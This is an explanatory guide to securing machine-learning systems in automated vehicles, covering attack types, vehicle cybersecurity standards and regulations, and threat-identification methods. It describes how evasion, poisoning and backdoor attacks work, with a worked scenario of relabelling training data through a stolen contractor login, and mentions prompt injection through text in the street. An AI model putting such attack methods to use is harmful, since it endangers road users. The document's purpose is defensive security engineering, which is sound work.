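# Cybersecurity for AI in safety-critical transport: from threat identification to incident response

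## How AI in transport works and how it can be attacked

Cybersecurity for AI in safety-critical transport means protecting the machine-learning systems in vehicles against deliberate interference. A machine-learning system is software that gets its behaviour from examples. Engineers collect data, such as street images with the pedestrians marked, and a training algorithm adjusts a model's numerical parameters until its outputs match the marks. Cars, aircraft, drones, ships and trains increasingly use such models to recognise objects, predict movement and steer. These uses are safety-critical because a wrong output can injure people.

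A driverless shuttle that carries passengers through a town might have cameras, lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) and a satellite positioning receiver. The manufacturer might train the shuttle's perception network, the model that finds objects in the sensor data, on recordings from the whole fleet and send new versions to the vehicles through the mobile network.

### Where machine learning sits in the vehicle

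*Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues, 2024) divides the work of an automated vehicle into operational layers and assesses how much each depends on AI.

| Layer | What it does in the shuttle | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Localisation | Finds the shuttle's position and heading on a digital map | Large |
| Perception and prediction | Finds vehicles, people and signs, and forecasts where the moving ones will go | Large |
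| Planning | Chooses a path and a speed for the next few seconds | Large |
| Control | Turns the path and speed into steering, acceleration and braking | Smaller |
| Interaction with people | Exchanges information with passengers and people in the street | Large |
| System management | Handles faults, data logging and event recording | Slight |

Real designs do not always keep these layers separate. Tesla replaced its older code with an end-to-end architecture, in which a single trained system handles most of the steps from sensor data to driving decisions, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, has also moved to fewer and larger models, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), but it rejects a fully end-to-end design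 because engineers cannot easily trace how such a system reaches a decision. The layers remain useful even for a merged model, because a defender can still ask what happens if the vehicle gets its position wrong or misses a pedestrian.

### From a camera image to the brakes

When a pedestrian steps into the road in front of the shuttle, the camera produces a grid of pixels, each a set of numbers for colour and brightness. The perception network passes the grid through many layers of filters and produces a list of objects, each with a location in the image, a label and a confidence score. Cameras estimate distance poorly, so the software combines this list with the lidar's measurements, a step called sensor fusion. The software then compares successive frames to calculate the pedestrian's speed and direction, which the prediction model uses to forecast her path.

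The planning layer uses that forecast, the shuttle's position on the map and the traffic rules to compute a trajectory, which is a series of points with a speed for each. Here the trajectory ends short of the pedestrian. The control layer repeatedly compares the planned speed with the measured speed and adjusts the brakes to close the gap. It has no information about whether the pedestrian exists, so it carries out the trajectory just as accurately when the data behind it is false.

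Some vehicles have a check between planning and control. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a separate onboard validation layer that verifies each trajectory the main model proposes. Such a layer can stop a dangerous plan, but if it works from the same list of objects as the planner, it can't detect that a plan would hit a pedestrian missing from that list.

Even a short delay in detecting a pedestrian can prevent the shuttle from stopping in time. At 20 kilometres per hour, the shuttle covers about 5.6 metres a second. With steady braking at 2.5 metres per second squared, it needs roughly 6 metres to stop, so it can stop well short of a pedestrian 15 metres ahead. If the network fails to detect the pedestrian for the first two seconds, the shuttle travels about 11 metres before it brakes, and the remaining 4 metres are too few to stop in.

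### What an attacker can damage

Security engineers describe the damage in terms of three properties. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can obtain information. An attacker violates it by copying the shuttle's perception network or the street video in its training set. Integrity means that data and outputs stay correct and free of tampering. A doctored sign violates it when it makes the network output "yield" instead of "stop". Availability means that a system works when someone needs it. An attacker who jams the satellite signal with radio noise makes positioning unavailable and may force the shuttle to halt.

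*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) defines a secure AI system as one that preserves these three properties under intentional attack. Their relative importance changes in transport. An outage in an office mostly causes delay, but a shuttle that stops on a level crossing is in danger, so availability is partly a matter of physical safety. Designers therefore give an automated vehicle a minimal-risk condition, which is the stable, stopped or otherwise safest state that it enters when it cannot continue.

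### The main kinds of attack

An evasion attack alters the sensor input to a model while the vehicle is in service, so that the model gives a wrong output. The attacker may paint the road, put stickers on a sign or place an object where the lidar will scan it, without ever touching the vehicle. Fernández Llorca and colleagues observe that most published attacks on automated vehicles target one component and do not trigger complex behaviour. A misread sign is therefore evidence that the classifier is weak, but only sometimes that the vehicle is dangerous.

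Spoofing also happens while the system is in use, but it targets the sensor or receiver. The attacker sends a false signal that the device accepts as real, for example a counterfeit satellite signal that shifts the shuttle's apparent position by several metres. Satellite positioning is open to intentional interference, as Dede, Naydenov and colleagues (2021) note in *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving*, a study for the European Union's cybersecurity agency and research centre. Better training on road images may help a network resist evasion attacks such as a doctored sign, but it cannot correct a false position from the receiver.

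In a poisoning attack, which comes earlier in a model's life, the attacker tampers with the training data, or with a pre-trained model that the manufacturer gets from a supplier, so that the resulting model misbehaves. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes data poisoning from model poisoning, in which the attacker alters the parameters directly. Fleets that learn from their own driving may be vulnerable to poisoning, because anyone who can alter the recordings or their labels can influence the next version of the software in every vehicle. At Waymo, software flags poor driving in the fleet's records, generates better alternatives as training data, and tests the retrained system in simulation before release. The shuttle's manufacturer uses a simpler version of this process.

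A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants by poisoning a model during training and that appears only when a chosen trigger, such as a particular sticker, is present. The attacker must later show the trigger to the vehicle in service. Ordinary poisoning tends to lower a model's accuracy, so a manufacturer will probably notice it before release. A backdoored model scores well on every test that lacks the trigger, which is why Fernández Llorca and colleagues consider backdoors the more severe problem. In 2024 they knew of no real poisoning incident against automated vehicles, so the concern rests on laboratory work.

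Attackers mostly steal models or data after deployment, although design choices made much earlier make the theft possible. An attacker can send a model many inputs and train a copy on its outputs, or recover the model from data passing between chips in the vehicle. Attackers can also extract information about the training data, including whether it contained a given record.

Language models are also open to prompt injection, in which an attacker supplies text that overrides the system's instructions. In the indirect form, the model picks up this text from an outside source such as a web page. Waymo now uses a vision-language model, which processes images and text together, to interpret rare scenes. An attacker could in principle target a vehicle with such a model through writing in the street. There is little research on this. *On the security and privacy of LLMs in Mobility* (Conti, Perinello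 and Salviati, 2026) reviewed 35 works that apply language and related models to urban mobility, mostly to traffic prediction and management, and found only one with even a partial vulnerability assessment.

All these attacks are easier the more the attacker knows about the model. With white-box access, the attacker knows its structure, parameters and training data. With black-box access, the attacker can at most submit inputs and observe outputs. Intermediate cases are called gray-box. Outsiders normally have only black-box access to the shuttle's network because the manufacturer keeps it secret. This secrecy gives limited protection, however, because inputs that fool one network often fool a similar one. Attackers can therefore build a substitute model and develop an attack on that. An attacker who steals the model does not need a substitute, so a breach of confidentiality can lead to a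 breach of integrity.

### How security differs from safety

Safety engineering deals with accidental harm, and security with deliberate harm. Lin and colleagues explain the difference using a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the message, which the receiver recomputes to detect accidental errors. This fails against an adversary, who can change the message and compute a new checksum. The sender therefore needs a message authentication code, which depends on a secret key. The shuttle's updates likewise need a cryptographic check, because a checksum can reveal a corrupted download but not a forged one.

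Safety calculations also assume that failures happen by chance. If camera and lidar each miss a pedestrian once in 10,000 encounters, and the misses are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian once in 100 million encounters. That figure no longer applies if an attacker prepares one object to defeat both sensors. A random two-second gap in detection will usually fall on an empty stretch of road, but an attacker can wait to cause one until someone is crossing. *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) makes the general point that engineers guarantee a system works if its environment meets certain assumptions, while in security the environment includes attackers who try to break those assumptions.

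The two fields still overlap, since a hijacked shuttle that crashes is both a security breach and a safety failure. Safety measures can also give attackers a way in. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a study of Chinese engineering terms for safety and security, gives the examples of remote diagnostic interfaces, emergency maintenance passwords and over-the-air update channels. The shuttle's manufacturer can use the update channel to correct a dangerous fault across the fleet overnight, but an attacker who controlled the channel could spread a dangerous fault just as fast.

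### Why a model can fail without a bug

An attack on ordinary software usually exploits a programming mistake, such as a missing check on the length of an input, which a patch can fix. A trained model can fail even when all of its code is correct.

A very simple classifier shows why. It multiplies each of a million pixel values by a weight, adds up the products and reports a pedestrian if the total exceeds zero. Suppose every weight is either 0.001 or −0.001. Random noise that moves each pixel up or down by 0.01 mostly cancels out and typically shifts the total by about 0.01. An attacker who knows the signs of the weights can choose the direction of each change so that they all push the total the same way, which shifts it by 10, a thousand times as far. A deep network is much more complicated, but for small changes to its input it often behaves rather like a weighted sum. Good results on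 noisy test images are therefore weak evidence of how it handles an image designed to fool it.

Fernández Llorca and colleagues therefore treat such inputs as inherent to how the models function. Vulnerabilities may also lie in the training data, as Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a preliminary NIST draft. So there may be no faulty code for a software patch to correct. The manufacturer can retrain the network with examples of the attack, but this protects against a limited set of attacks and can reduce accuracy on normal images. Vassilev and colleagues add that widely used learning algorithms lack security proofs comparable to those behind some modern cryptography, so most defences are supported only by experiments and may fail against new attack techniques.

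Conventional security remains just as important. The shuttle also relies on operating systems, radio links and update servers that have ordinary bugs, and an intruder who can change the list of detected objects doesn't need to fool the neural network that produced it. Fernández Llorca and colleagues report that traditional vulnerabilities seem more common in practice than attacks on models.

### AI as target, attacker's tool and defender's tool

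Megas and colleagues organise their draft around three roles AI can play in an attack. It can be the target, as when someone poisons the perception network. It can be the attacker's tool, for instance to search the update server for weaknesses faster. It can also be the defender's tool, as in software that sifts a fleet's alarms for the few that matter. The defender's model can also be a target, since an attacker may try to evade or poison it. Security work for a vehicle centres on AI as the target, because conventional cybersecurity methods leave the largest gaps there.

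### The security lifecycle

An AI model needs protection from the time its first data is collected until it is retired. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* divides this period into design, development, deployment and operation. It lists fifteen families of security controls, eleven of which appear in all four phases, including access control, data provenance and logging. The repetition is deliberate, because checking the origin of data is a different task when the manufacturer selects a training set than when recordings arrive daily from the fleet.

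Within that life the security work has its own order, which for road vehicles largely follows the standard ISO/SAE 21434:

1. Plan the work: settle which rules apply, what the system includes and who is responsible.
2. Identify the assets, meaning anything whose compromise could cause harm, and the threats to them.
3. Trace the steps by which an attacker could carry out each threat.
4. Test the system for vulnerabilities that would make those steps possible.
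5. Estimate the risk from the ease of the attack and the severity of the harm.
6. Choose protective measures, and decide which remaining risk to accept.
7. Watch for attacks in operation.
8. Respond to incidents, restore safe service and feed the findings back into the plan.

The last step leads back to the first. Suppose several shuttles brake hard at the same bend for an obstacle that isn't there. The operator takes them off that stretch, and investigators trace the false detections to a pattern someone put on a wall. The team adds the attack to its list of threats, raises its estimate of how easy such attacks are, and retrains the network. Retraining produces a new model with its own weaknesses, so the team has to repeat the tests before deploying it to the fleet.

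## Planning the security work: rules, scope and responsibilities

Before the shuttle's security team looks for threats, it must find out which rules apply, decide what the system under analysis includes, and agree with suppliers on who does each task. Mistakes at this stage are hard to notice later, because if nobody lists an asset, the team never identifies threats to it, tests it or assigns it a risk value.

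### ISO/SAE 21434 from concept to decommissioning

The main engineering standard is ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021). It sets requirements for processes and leaves the choice of technology to the manufacturer. Each activity produces a work product, such as a specification or a test report, which later activities use as input.

Some of the security work is continuous: setting company policy, managing the project, dividing tasks with suppliers and watching for new vulnerabilities. The rest follows the stages of the vehicle's life.

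| Phase | What happens for the shuttle |
|---|---|
| Concept | The team defines the system, assesses its risks and sets goals, such as preventing anyone from altering the list of detected objects |
| Product development | Engineers turn each goal into requirements, such as authenticated messages between the perception computer and the planner, then build and verify them |
| Validation | Testers confirm on a complete shuttle that the goals are adequate and that the design achieves them |
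| Production | The factory installs cryptographic keys without exposing them and closes the ports that developers used |
| Operations and maintenance | The manufacturer responds to incidents and sends updates |
| End of support and decommissioning | The manufacturer announces when security updates will stop, and the operator erases keys and recordings before scrapping a vehicle |

The phases don't have to run in this order. Each time the manufacturer retrains the perception network, part of the shuttle returns from the operations phase to the development phase. The methods for threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) are in a separate clause so that a team can use them in any phase.

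The standard applies to an "item", a component or set of components that implements a vehicle-level function, such as braking. It covers vehicles in series production, so a few prototype shuttles on a trial route would fall outside it. The team collects its evidence in a cybersecurity case, a structured argument that the risks are not unreasonable.

### What Regulation 155 requires

ISO/SAE 21434 is voluntary, but UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) is binding in the countries that apply it. UNECE, the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, hosts the negotiations on vehicle rules. The regulation requires type approval, in which an authority checks a vehicle design before the manufacturer may sell it. According to *UN R155 compliance*, a guide from the vehicle-security company VicOne, the regulation has applied to all new vehicles in the EU since July 2024 and to new vehicle types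 in Great Britain since June 2026. Many manufacturers use ISO/SAE 21434 to comply with the regulation.

The manufacturer first needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, the organisation-wide processes for handling cyber risk. It must show the authority how it identifies, assesses and treats risks, tests vehicles, keeps its risk assessments current, manages its suppliers, and detects and responds to attacks. The certificate lasts at most three years. The authority can check the processes at any time and withdraw the certificate if they no longer comply.

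Each vehicle type then needs its own approval. The manufacturer must identify the critical elements of the design and carry out an exhaustive risk assessment that covers interactions with external systems. It must consider every threat listed in an annex to the regulation, apply proportionate protection, test it, and equip the vehicle to detect attacks and preserve evidence of them. The authority reviews the documents and tests a sample of the measures on a real vehicle, concentrating on the high risks. It must refuse approval if the manufacturer ignored a listed threat.

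The management system has to cover a vehicle type until the last vehicle of that type leaves the road, which may be many years after production ends. To correct a weakness in the shuttle's trained model at that point, the manufacturer will need the old datasets, labels and training code, so the plan should specify who keeps them. It is less clear who enforces these duties so long after production. GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle regulation, records a request to UNECE's working party for guidance on this question.

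The manufacturer must also notify the authority of any modification that affects the vehicle's technical performance in cybersecurity. Retraining a network might count as one, so it is better to agree with the authority in advance on which retrainings do. A companion rule, Regulation 156, requires a certified management system for software updates, according to the NIS Cooperation Group's *Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026), a risk assessment by EU member states.

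### The 2026 rules for automated driving

On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations voted for Regulation No. 185 and a parallel global technical regulation, No. 26, both on automated driving systems. There are two texts because countries belong to different treaties. Under the 1958 Agreement, an approval by one country's authority is valid in the others that apply the regulation. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, explains in its notice *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) that each country under the 1998 Agreement is expected to start incorporating some or all of the text into its own law.

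Regulation 185 isn't yet in force. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) sent the treaty parties a notice that still describes it as a draft. It will count as adopted and take effect unless more than one-fifth of the parties object within six months, so it can't take effect before late January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the rules would enter into force in about a month, but that can't be right for Regulation 185.

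Both texts rely less on pass/fail tests than on evidence from the manufacturer, according to the meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes the main parts of the January draft:

- A safety management system, which auditors examine, covers the automated driving system from development to its use on the road.
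- A safety case sets out claims, arguments and evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent and careful human.
- In-service monitoring obliges the manufacturer to report critical and significant occurrences after deployment.
- A data storage system in the vehicle records safety-relevant information.

The two texts appear to add little of their own on cybersecurity. According to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by a vehicle-security vendor, they treat cybersecurity as a duty throughout the vehicle's life, consistent with Regulations 155 and 156. A proposal for the accompanying guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would require manufacturers to report any cybersecurity threat to a safety-relevant electronic control unit, in line with Regulation 155 where that applies. A control unit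 is a computer inside the vehicle, so this wording would not clearly cover tampering with a training set on a server, even though the effects end up in the vehicle.

The safety case nevertheless depends on security. Suppose it cites a test in which the shuttle's network detected 99 per cent of pedestrians. That figure is evidence only if nobody tampered with the test images or labels, or with the network between testing and release. The safety team should list such assumptions, and the security team should treat each as something to protect.

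A manufacturer in the EU can seek type approval for fully automated vehicles such as the shuttle without waiting for Regulation 185. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) already provides for this approval and also requires a safety management system.

### How far the EU AI Act reaches

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Paragraph 5 lists attacks that vehicle law does not name: data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion, attacks on confidentiality and the exploitation of flaws in a model. Where appropriate, the provider must have measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control these attacks.

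For motor vehicles, however, Article 15 applies only through type-approval law. The Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements, including those in Article 15, into account when it writes new technical rules for AI safety components in vehicles. The shuttle's perception network therefore needs no separate assessment under the Act, though future type-approval rules may contain similar requirements. Article 15 can apply directly to an AI system that a town uses as a safety component in managing road traffic.

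Amendments in 2026 postponed the high-risk obligations from August 2026 to December 2027 for the uses that the Act itself lists, including road traffic management, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The date on which Article 15 becomes binding on the shuttle depends instead on when the Commission changes the vehicle rules.

The most detailed account of what compliance might involve is *Artificial intelligence* (prEN 18282), a draft from the European standards bodies CEN-CENELEC that went out to national members for comment in May 2026. It sets out measures for each of the attacks in Article 15. Providers would also have to work from a list of AI-specific assets, state how much they assume the attacker knows when they test, repeat tests when certain events in the system's life occur, and set acceptance criteria. The draft leaves conventional IT security to other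 standards. It acknowledges that nobody can eliminate every risk, and it allows alternative measures if the provider justifies them.

The planned publication date is January 2027. The shuttle's manufacturer can use the draft voluntarily as a checklist, because it can also apply to systems outside the high-risk category. Following it would not give the shuttle type approval.

### What the car standards leave out

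The terms in ISO/SAE 21434 are broad enough to cover machine learning. The standard defines a weakness as a defect "or characteristic" that can lead to undesirable behaviour, which includes a network's susceptibility to evasion even when the code is correct. But it has no specific requirements for datasets, labels or training. The threat annex of Regulation 155 includes false satellite messages and interference with sensors, but no entry mentions training data or a learned model. Manufacturers have to add threats to these under their general duty to consider other relevant threats.

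ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, a preliminary standard that the ISO can issue faster than a full one. It gives engineers a lifecycle for AI components, including how to specify and check datasets, analyse errors and argue that the result is safe. It addresses harm caused by inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors, so a check that satisfies it may still miss an attack. For example, if someone alters 50 of 500,000 labels and reviewers inspect a random 1 per cent of the dataset, they have about a 60 per cent chance of seeing none of the altered labels. If they do find one, it will probably look like an ordinary mistake.

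Another specification, ISO/SAE PAS 8475, would help customers tell suppliers how much security they want. Wooderson (2025) describes its two concepts in *Cybersecurity Assurance Levels Supporting ISO/SAE 21434 Objectives*. The first, the assurance level, sets how rigorously engineers must work on a given security goal. They derive it from the severity of the harm and the route of the attack, and apply it to every component that serves the goal. In Wooderson's proposed scheme, the lowest level needs no independent assessment, and the highest needs an assessor who is independent of the department that did the work. The second concept, targeted attack feasibility, is how hard an attack should be once the protection is in place.

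Such a target suits protecting a weights file, where engineers can judge how strong a signature is. It is harder to use for evasion attacks, since most defences are supported only by experiments. Wooderson expected publication in early 2026, but DIN's *Road vehicles* (2026), a catalogue entry from the German standards institute, still lists the July 2026 edition as a draft.

The second edition of ISO/SAE 21434 will not close the gap soon. In *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434*, Krzeszewski (2025) said development would start in 2026 and take three years or more, so publication before 2029 is unlikely. The working group has decided to keep the present scope, which excludes external systems, but the new edition will refer to other standards for them and clarify how they relate to the vehicle. It will also give more guidance to suppliers who assess risk with only partial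 information, as companies that sell pre-trained models usually do.

### Drawing the shuttle's boundary

The item is the shuttle's automated driving function, from the sensors to the commands for steering and brakes. It includes the cameras, lidar, satellite receiver, onboard computers, the networks between them and the modem that receives updates. The servers that store recordings, train the perception network and distribute software are outside the vehicle. ISO/SAE 21434 permits the team to consider such systems but doesn't cover them. The annex to Regulation 155 does include attacks through back-end servers.

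The team therefore draws an inner boundary around the item and an outer boundary around everything it will analyse. A useful test for including a system within the outer boundary is whether someone could use it to change the shuttle's behaviour without touching the vehicle. The training pipeline, the map service and the operator's control room all pass this test. The satellites also pass, but the manufacturer does not control them, so the team analyses the receiver and records the assumption that satellite signals may be false or absent.

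| Asset | Who holds it | What could happen if an attacker compromises it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data and satellite position | Shuttle | The shuttle misses a pedestrian or leaves its lane |
| Detected objects and planned trajectory | Shuttle | The shuttle carries out a dangerous plan |
| Digital map | Map supplier, shuttle | The shuttle applies a wrong speed limit or lane layout |
| Fleet recordings and test images | Manufacturer | The next network learns the wrong behaviour, or a test hides it |
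| Labels | Manufacturer | The network learns to ignore certain people or objects |
| Pre-trained network | Model supplier | Networks built on it may inherit a backdoor |
| Trained weights | Manufacturer, shuttle | An altered network misses obstacles; a stolen copy helps an attacker prepare evasion attacks |
| Training pipeline: code, settings and servers | Manufacturer | An intruder changes a network before anyone tests or signs it |
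| Update channel and signing keys | Manufacturer | An attacker installs software across the fleet |
| Event logs | Shuttle, operator | Investigators cannot reconstruct an incident |

ISO/SAE 21434 defines a damage scenario as one that affects a road user, so a purely commercial loss from the theft of trained weights would not qualify. The team can still justify keeping the weights secret, because a copy gives the attacker white-box access and makes a collision easier to cause. The team should record this reasoning in the entry for the weights, or a later reviewer may remove the protection to save money.

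The NIS Cooperation Group rates vehicle control and decision-making systems as particularly critical because attacks on them can kill people. It also rates communication and cloud systems as critical, partly because attackers typically enter through them. The shuttle's list needs to include both kinds of system, even those that can't injure anyone directly, such as a labelling server.

### Dividing the duties

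Only a vehicle manufacturer can obtain approval under Regulation 155, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating* by the Vehicle Certification Agency, the UK approval authority. The manufacturer remains responsible for parts it didn't make and has to pass security requirements on to their suppliers by contract. ISO/SAE 21434 calls such a contract a cybersecurity interface agreement. It records which security activities the customer does and which the supplier does. The shuttle's manufacturer is the customer in its agreements with the model and map suppliers. It can use the same format with the operator, this time as the supplier.

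| Party | Duties in the agreements |
|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Assess the risk of the whole system; control recordings and labels; train and test the final network; sign updates; decide which residual risk to accept |
| Model supplier | Document where the pre-training data came from; sign each delivered network; state which attacks it tested; report intrusions and vulnerabilities |
| Map supplier | Sign each map; log who changed what; correct dangerous errors within an agreed time |
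| Operator | Control access to the depot; keep shuttles updated; report unexplained braking or position errors; preserve logs |

Exponent (2025), an engineering consultancy, recommends obligations that the customer can measure, such as a list of all software components, deadlines for responding to vulnerabilities, signed updates and logs that prove their origin. It also recommends tracking the versions and origins of datasets and models. A clause requiring the model supplier to report any unauthorised access to its training data within five working days gives the manufacturer something to check, whereas a clause that the supplier "shall follow good security practice" is of little use in a dispute.

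The model supplier probably sells the same pre-trained network to several customers and has never analysed the shuttle. ISO/SAE 21434 calls such a component "out-of-context", and its developer works from assumed requirements. The supplier may have assumed, for example, that a human driver would be supervising. The agreement should require the supplier to disclose its assumptions, and the manufacturer should check each one against the real shuttle.

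A contract offers much less protection against a supplier that acts maliciously or under pressure. The NIS Cooperation Group identified 107 risks and ranked 14 as the most serious. Several of these involve suppliers that a government or military might force to insert hidden functions. Such a supplier can bypass many of the controls that type approval requires by using its legitimate access or a normal update. The group recommends restricting high-risk suppliers, especially for decision-making systems and for components that receive remote updates. The shuttle's manufacturer can also test every delivered network itself and refuse suppliers direct access to its vehicles.

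### A training pipeline outside the boundary

If the team had stopped at the inner boundary, it would have protected the weights from the moment the manufacturer signed them, by encrypting the update channel and having each shuttle verify the signature before installing anything. Nobody would have assessed the labelling tool, which the team would have regarded as an office application.

An intruder uses a contractor's stolen password to log in to the labelling tool and relabels people with large umbrellas as background. The manufacturer trains the next network on these labels. The intruder has not changed the labels on the test images, where people with large umbrellas make up 0.2 per cent of pedestrians. Even if the new network misses every one of them, its overall detection rate falls only from 99.0 to 98.8 per cent, which engineers may attribute to normal variation between training runs.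 They sign the network and send it to the fleet, where every shuttle installs it because the signature is valid.

All the protection inside the boundary worked as designed. The annex to UNECE's regulation describes this kind of attack, in which someone manipulates software before it goes through an intact update process. But a team that takes "software" to mean only program code could still overlook the labels.

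The omission also makes recovery harder. After a shuttle fails to brake for a woman with an umbrella in the rain, investigators find no fault in the vehicle. The labelling tool kept no record of changes, so they can't tell which labels the intruder altered or when. The contractor isn't contractually required to help them. The manufacturer can put the previous network back into service, but it can't know whether that network was also trained on altered labels until it has rechecked them.

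## Identifying threats to the AI system

To identify threats, the team asks which security property each of the shuttle's ten listed assets could lose, what harm would follow, who could cause the loss, and how. The harm is the damage scenario, and the four answers together make a threat scenario.

### From an asset to a threat scenario

ISO/SAE 21434 illustrates the method with a headlamp, and *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (Marques, Villela and colleagues, 2026) uses the same example. One of the car's computers sends a signal that turns the headlamps on or off. The asset is that signal, and the property to protect is its integrity. If the signal is false, the headlamps may go out at night and the car may hit a tree. The threat scenario also includes the cause, which is an attacker sending a counterfeit "off" signal.

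If the shuttle's list of detected objects loses integrity, a pedestrian may be missing from it and the shuttle may hit her. A passer-by could cause this by putting a misleading pattern in the camera's view, a contractor by corrupting the training labels, and an intruder by deleting the pedestrian from the list as it crosses the onboard network. The team records three threat scenarios for this one damage scenario because each needs different protection. For example, authenticating messages on the onboard network would stop only the intruder.

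It helps to identify possible harms before considering who might cause them. This rules out harmless attacks early and keeps each serious harm on the list until someone has looked properly for a way to cause it. Each threat should also be specific enough to test. For example, "hackers could manipulate the AI" is too vague.

### STRIDE and CAPEC

People who list threats from memory tend to list the attacks they have read about. STRIDE, a checklist from Microsoft, makes the search more systematic. It is named after the initials of six types of threat, each of which violates a different security property.

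| Threat type | Property violated | Example for the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | A server poses as the manufacturer's update server |
| Tampering | Integrity | Someone edits the labels in the training set |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation (nobody can deny their own actions) | A labeller denies making an edit, and no log proves it |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | A thief copies the trained weights |
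| Denial of service | Availability | A flood of messages blocks the onboard network |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | A depot worker's diagnostic account gains control of the brakes |

Czekster (2025), in *Showcasing standards and approaches for cybersecurity, safety, and privacy issues*, recommends using STRIDE early in design, together with data-flow diagrams, which show where data comes from and where it goes. The team draws every component and every flow between them, then checks each one against STRIDE's six threat types. Drawing the diagram also helps the team notice flows it might otherwise miss, such as the one from the labelling tool to the training server.

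STRIDE lists types of threat but not methods of attack. A team can look these methods up in CAPEC (Common Attack Pattern Enumeration and Classification), a catalogue of more than 500 attack patterns maintained by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. An entry describes the steps of an attack, the skills it requires, the weaknesses it exploits and its usual consequences.

Marques and colleagues combine STRIDE and CAPEC within TARA. They load CAPEC into a database, tag each attack pattern with its STRIDE types and link the result to the standard's terms, so that an analyst who has found a spoofing threat can look up patterns an attacker might use to carry it out. For the headlamp, they select one pattern in which the attacker weakens the encryption between two Bluetooth devices and impersonates one of them, and another in which the attacker overloads the Bluetooth software. The steps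 in each entry then serve as a draft attack path. The evaluation covers only these two threats, both involving Bluetooth, for which CAPEC already has entries. The study also derives risk values from CAPEC's ratings, but its formula, as described, treats attacks that need more skill as easier to carry out. The pattern matching is therefore more useful than the risk values.

Both aids fit machine learning poorly. When someone puts stickers on a stop sign, the camera records the altered sign accurately, and nobody has changed any data inside the shuttle. An analyst could call this tampering with the environment or spoofing a sign, but neither label identifies the cause, which is how the network learned to distinguish signs. Copying a model through thousands of queries discloses information, although each query on its own may be permitted. CAPEC helps most when the analyst can name a technology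 or software weakness to look up, and a correctly programmed network does not give the analyst either one.

*Risk Assessment and Threat Modeling for safe autonomous driving technology* (Wong Paz, Balan and colleagues, 2025) uses STRIDE to model 42 threats to an autonomous vehicle. For "machine learning tampering", it recommends monitoring changes in data, but this advice is too general to guide a test. Three other threats concern snow, rain and fog. The text describes a hypothetical attacker with a fog machine or artificial snow, but the table mostly describes the effects of bad weather. It recommends heated sensors and waterproof lenses, which may be good measures but don't address an attacker.

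### What the NIST taxonomy and ATLAS add

NIST's taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, fills much of this gap. It sorts attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the model's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The team can use these headings to identify threats. In the umbrella attack on the labelling tool, the stage is training, the goal is to make the network miss certain people, the capability is editing labels, and the attacker needs almost no knowledge of the network.

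Changing one or two of these answers produces new candidate threats. If the attacker has the same goal but can only place things beside the road, the result is an evasion attack on a shuttle in service. If that attacker also has a stolen copy of the model's weights, that is another candidate.

The taxonomy also separates predictive from generative AI, as HSToday's *NIST Releases Final Report on AI/ML Cybersecurity Threats and Mitigations* explains. The shuttle's perception network is predictive. If the manufacturer adds a language model, it will also need the generative part of the taxonomy.

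ATLAS, another MITRE catalogue, covers attacks on AI systems. It groups techniques under tactics, which are the attacker's immediate aims, and includes mitigations and case studies. ATLAS changes quickly, so the team should note which version it used. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) gives 66 techniques for the September 2025 version, and Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* gives 84 for November, with more on AI agents added in February 2026.

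ATLAS now grades each technique by the evidence behind it, starting with "feasible" for techniques that have worked in research. This matters for vehicles because so many attacks on perception come from laboratories. The team shouldn't delete a threat because its evidence is academic, but it should record that it is. Some of the work around ATLAS concerns office systems, and MITRE (2026) reports that its first scenarios for rehearsing attacks included prompt injection against organisations' chatbots. Neither ATLAS nor the NIST taxonomy covers the consequences of a shuttle braking two seconds late, so the team has to assess the damage in its own analysis.

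### A joint analysis of hazards and threats

Hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), from the standard ISO 26262, is the safety counterpart to threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). It covers harm caused by malfunctions, not by attacks. In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) combine HARA with TARA and apply both to the neural networks in a car's perception system.

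In the six-step workflow, analysts define one item for both procedures, examine its functions and assets, identify hazards and threats, assess the risks, classify them, and set safety goals and security measures. The item is the perception module of a car at SAE Level 3 or above, which drives itself under at least some conditions. The module takes in camera images and sends the planner either a list of objects or a map that labels every part of the image.

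The analysis starts from five limitations of neural networks listed in an earlier taxonomy and looks for a hazard and a threat under each.

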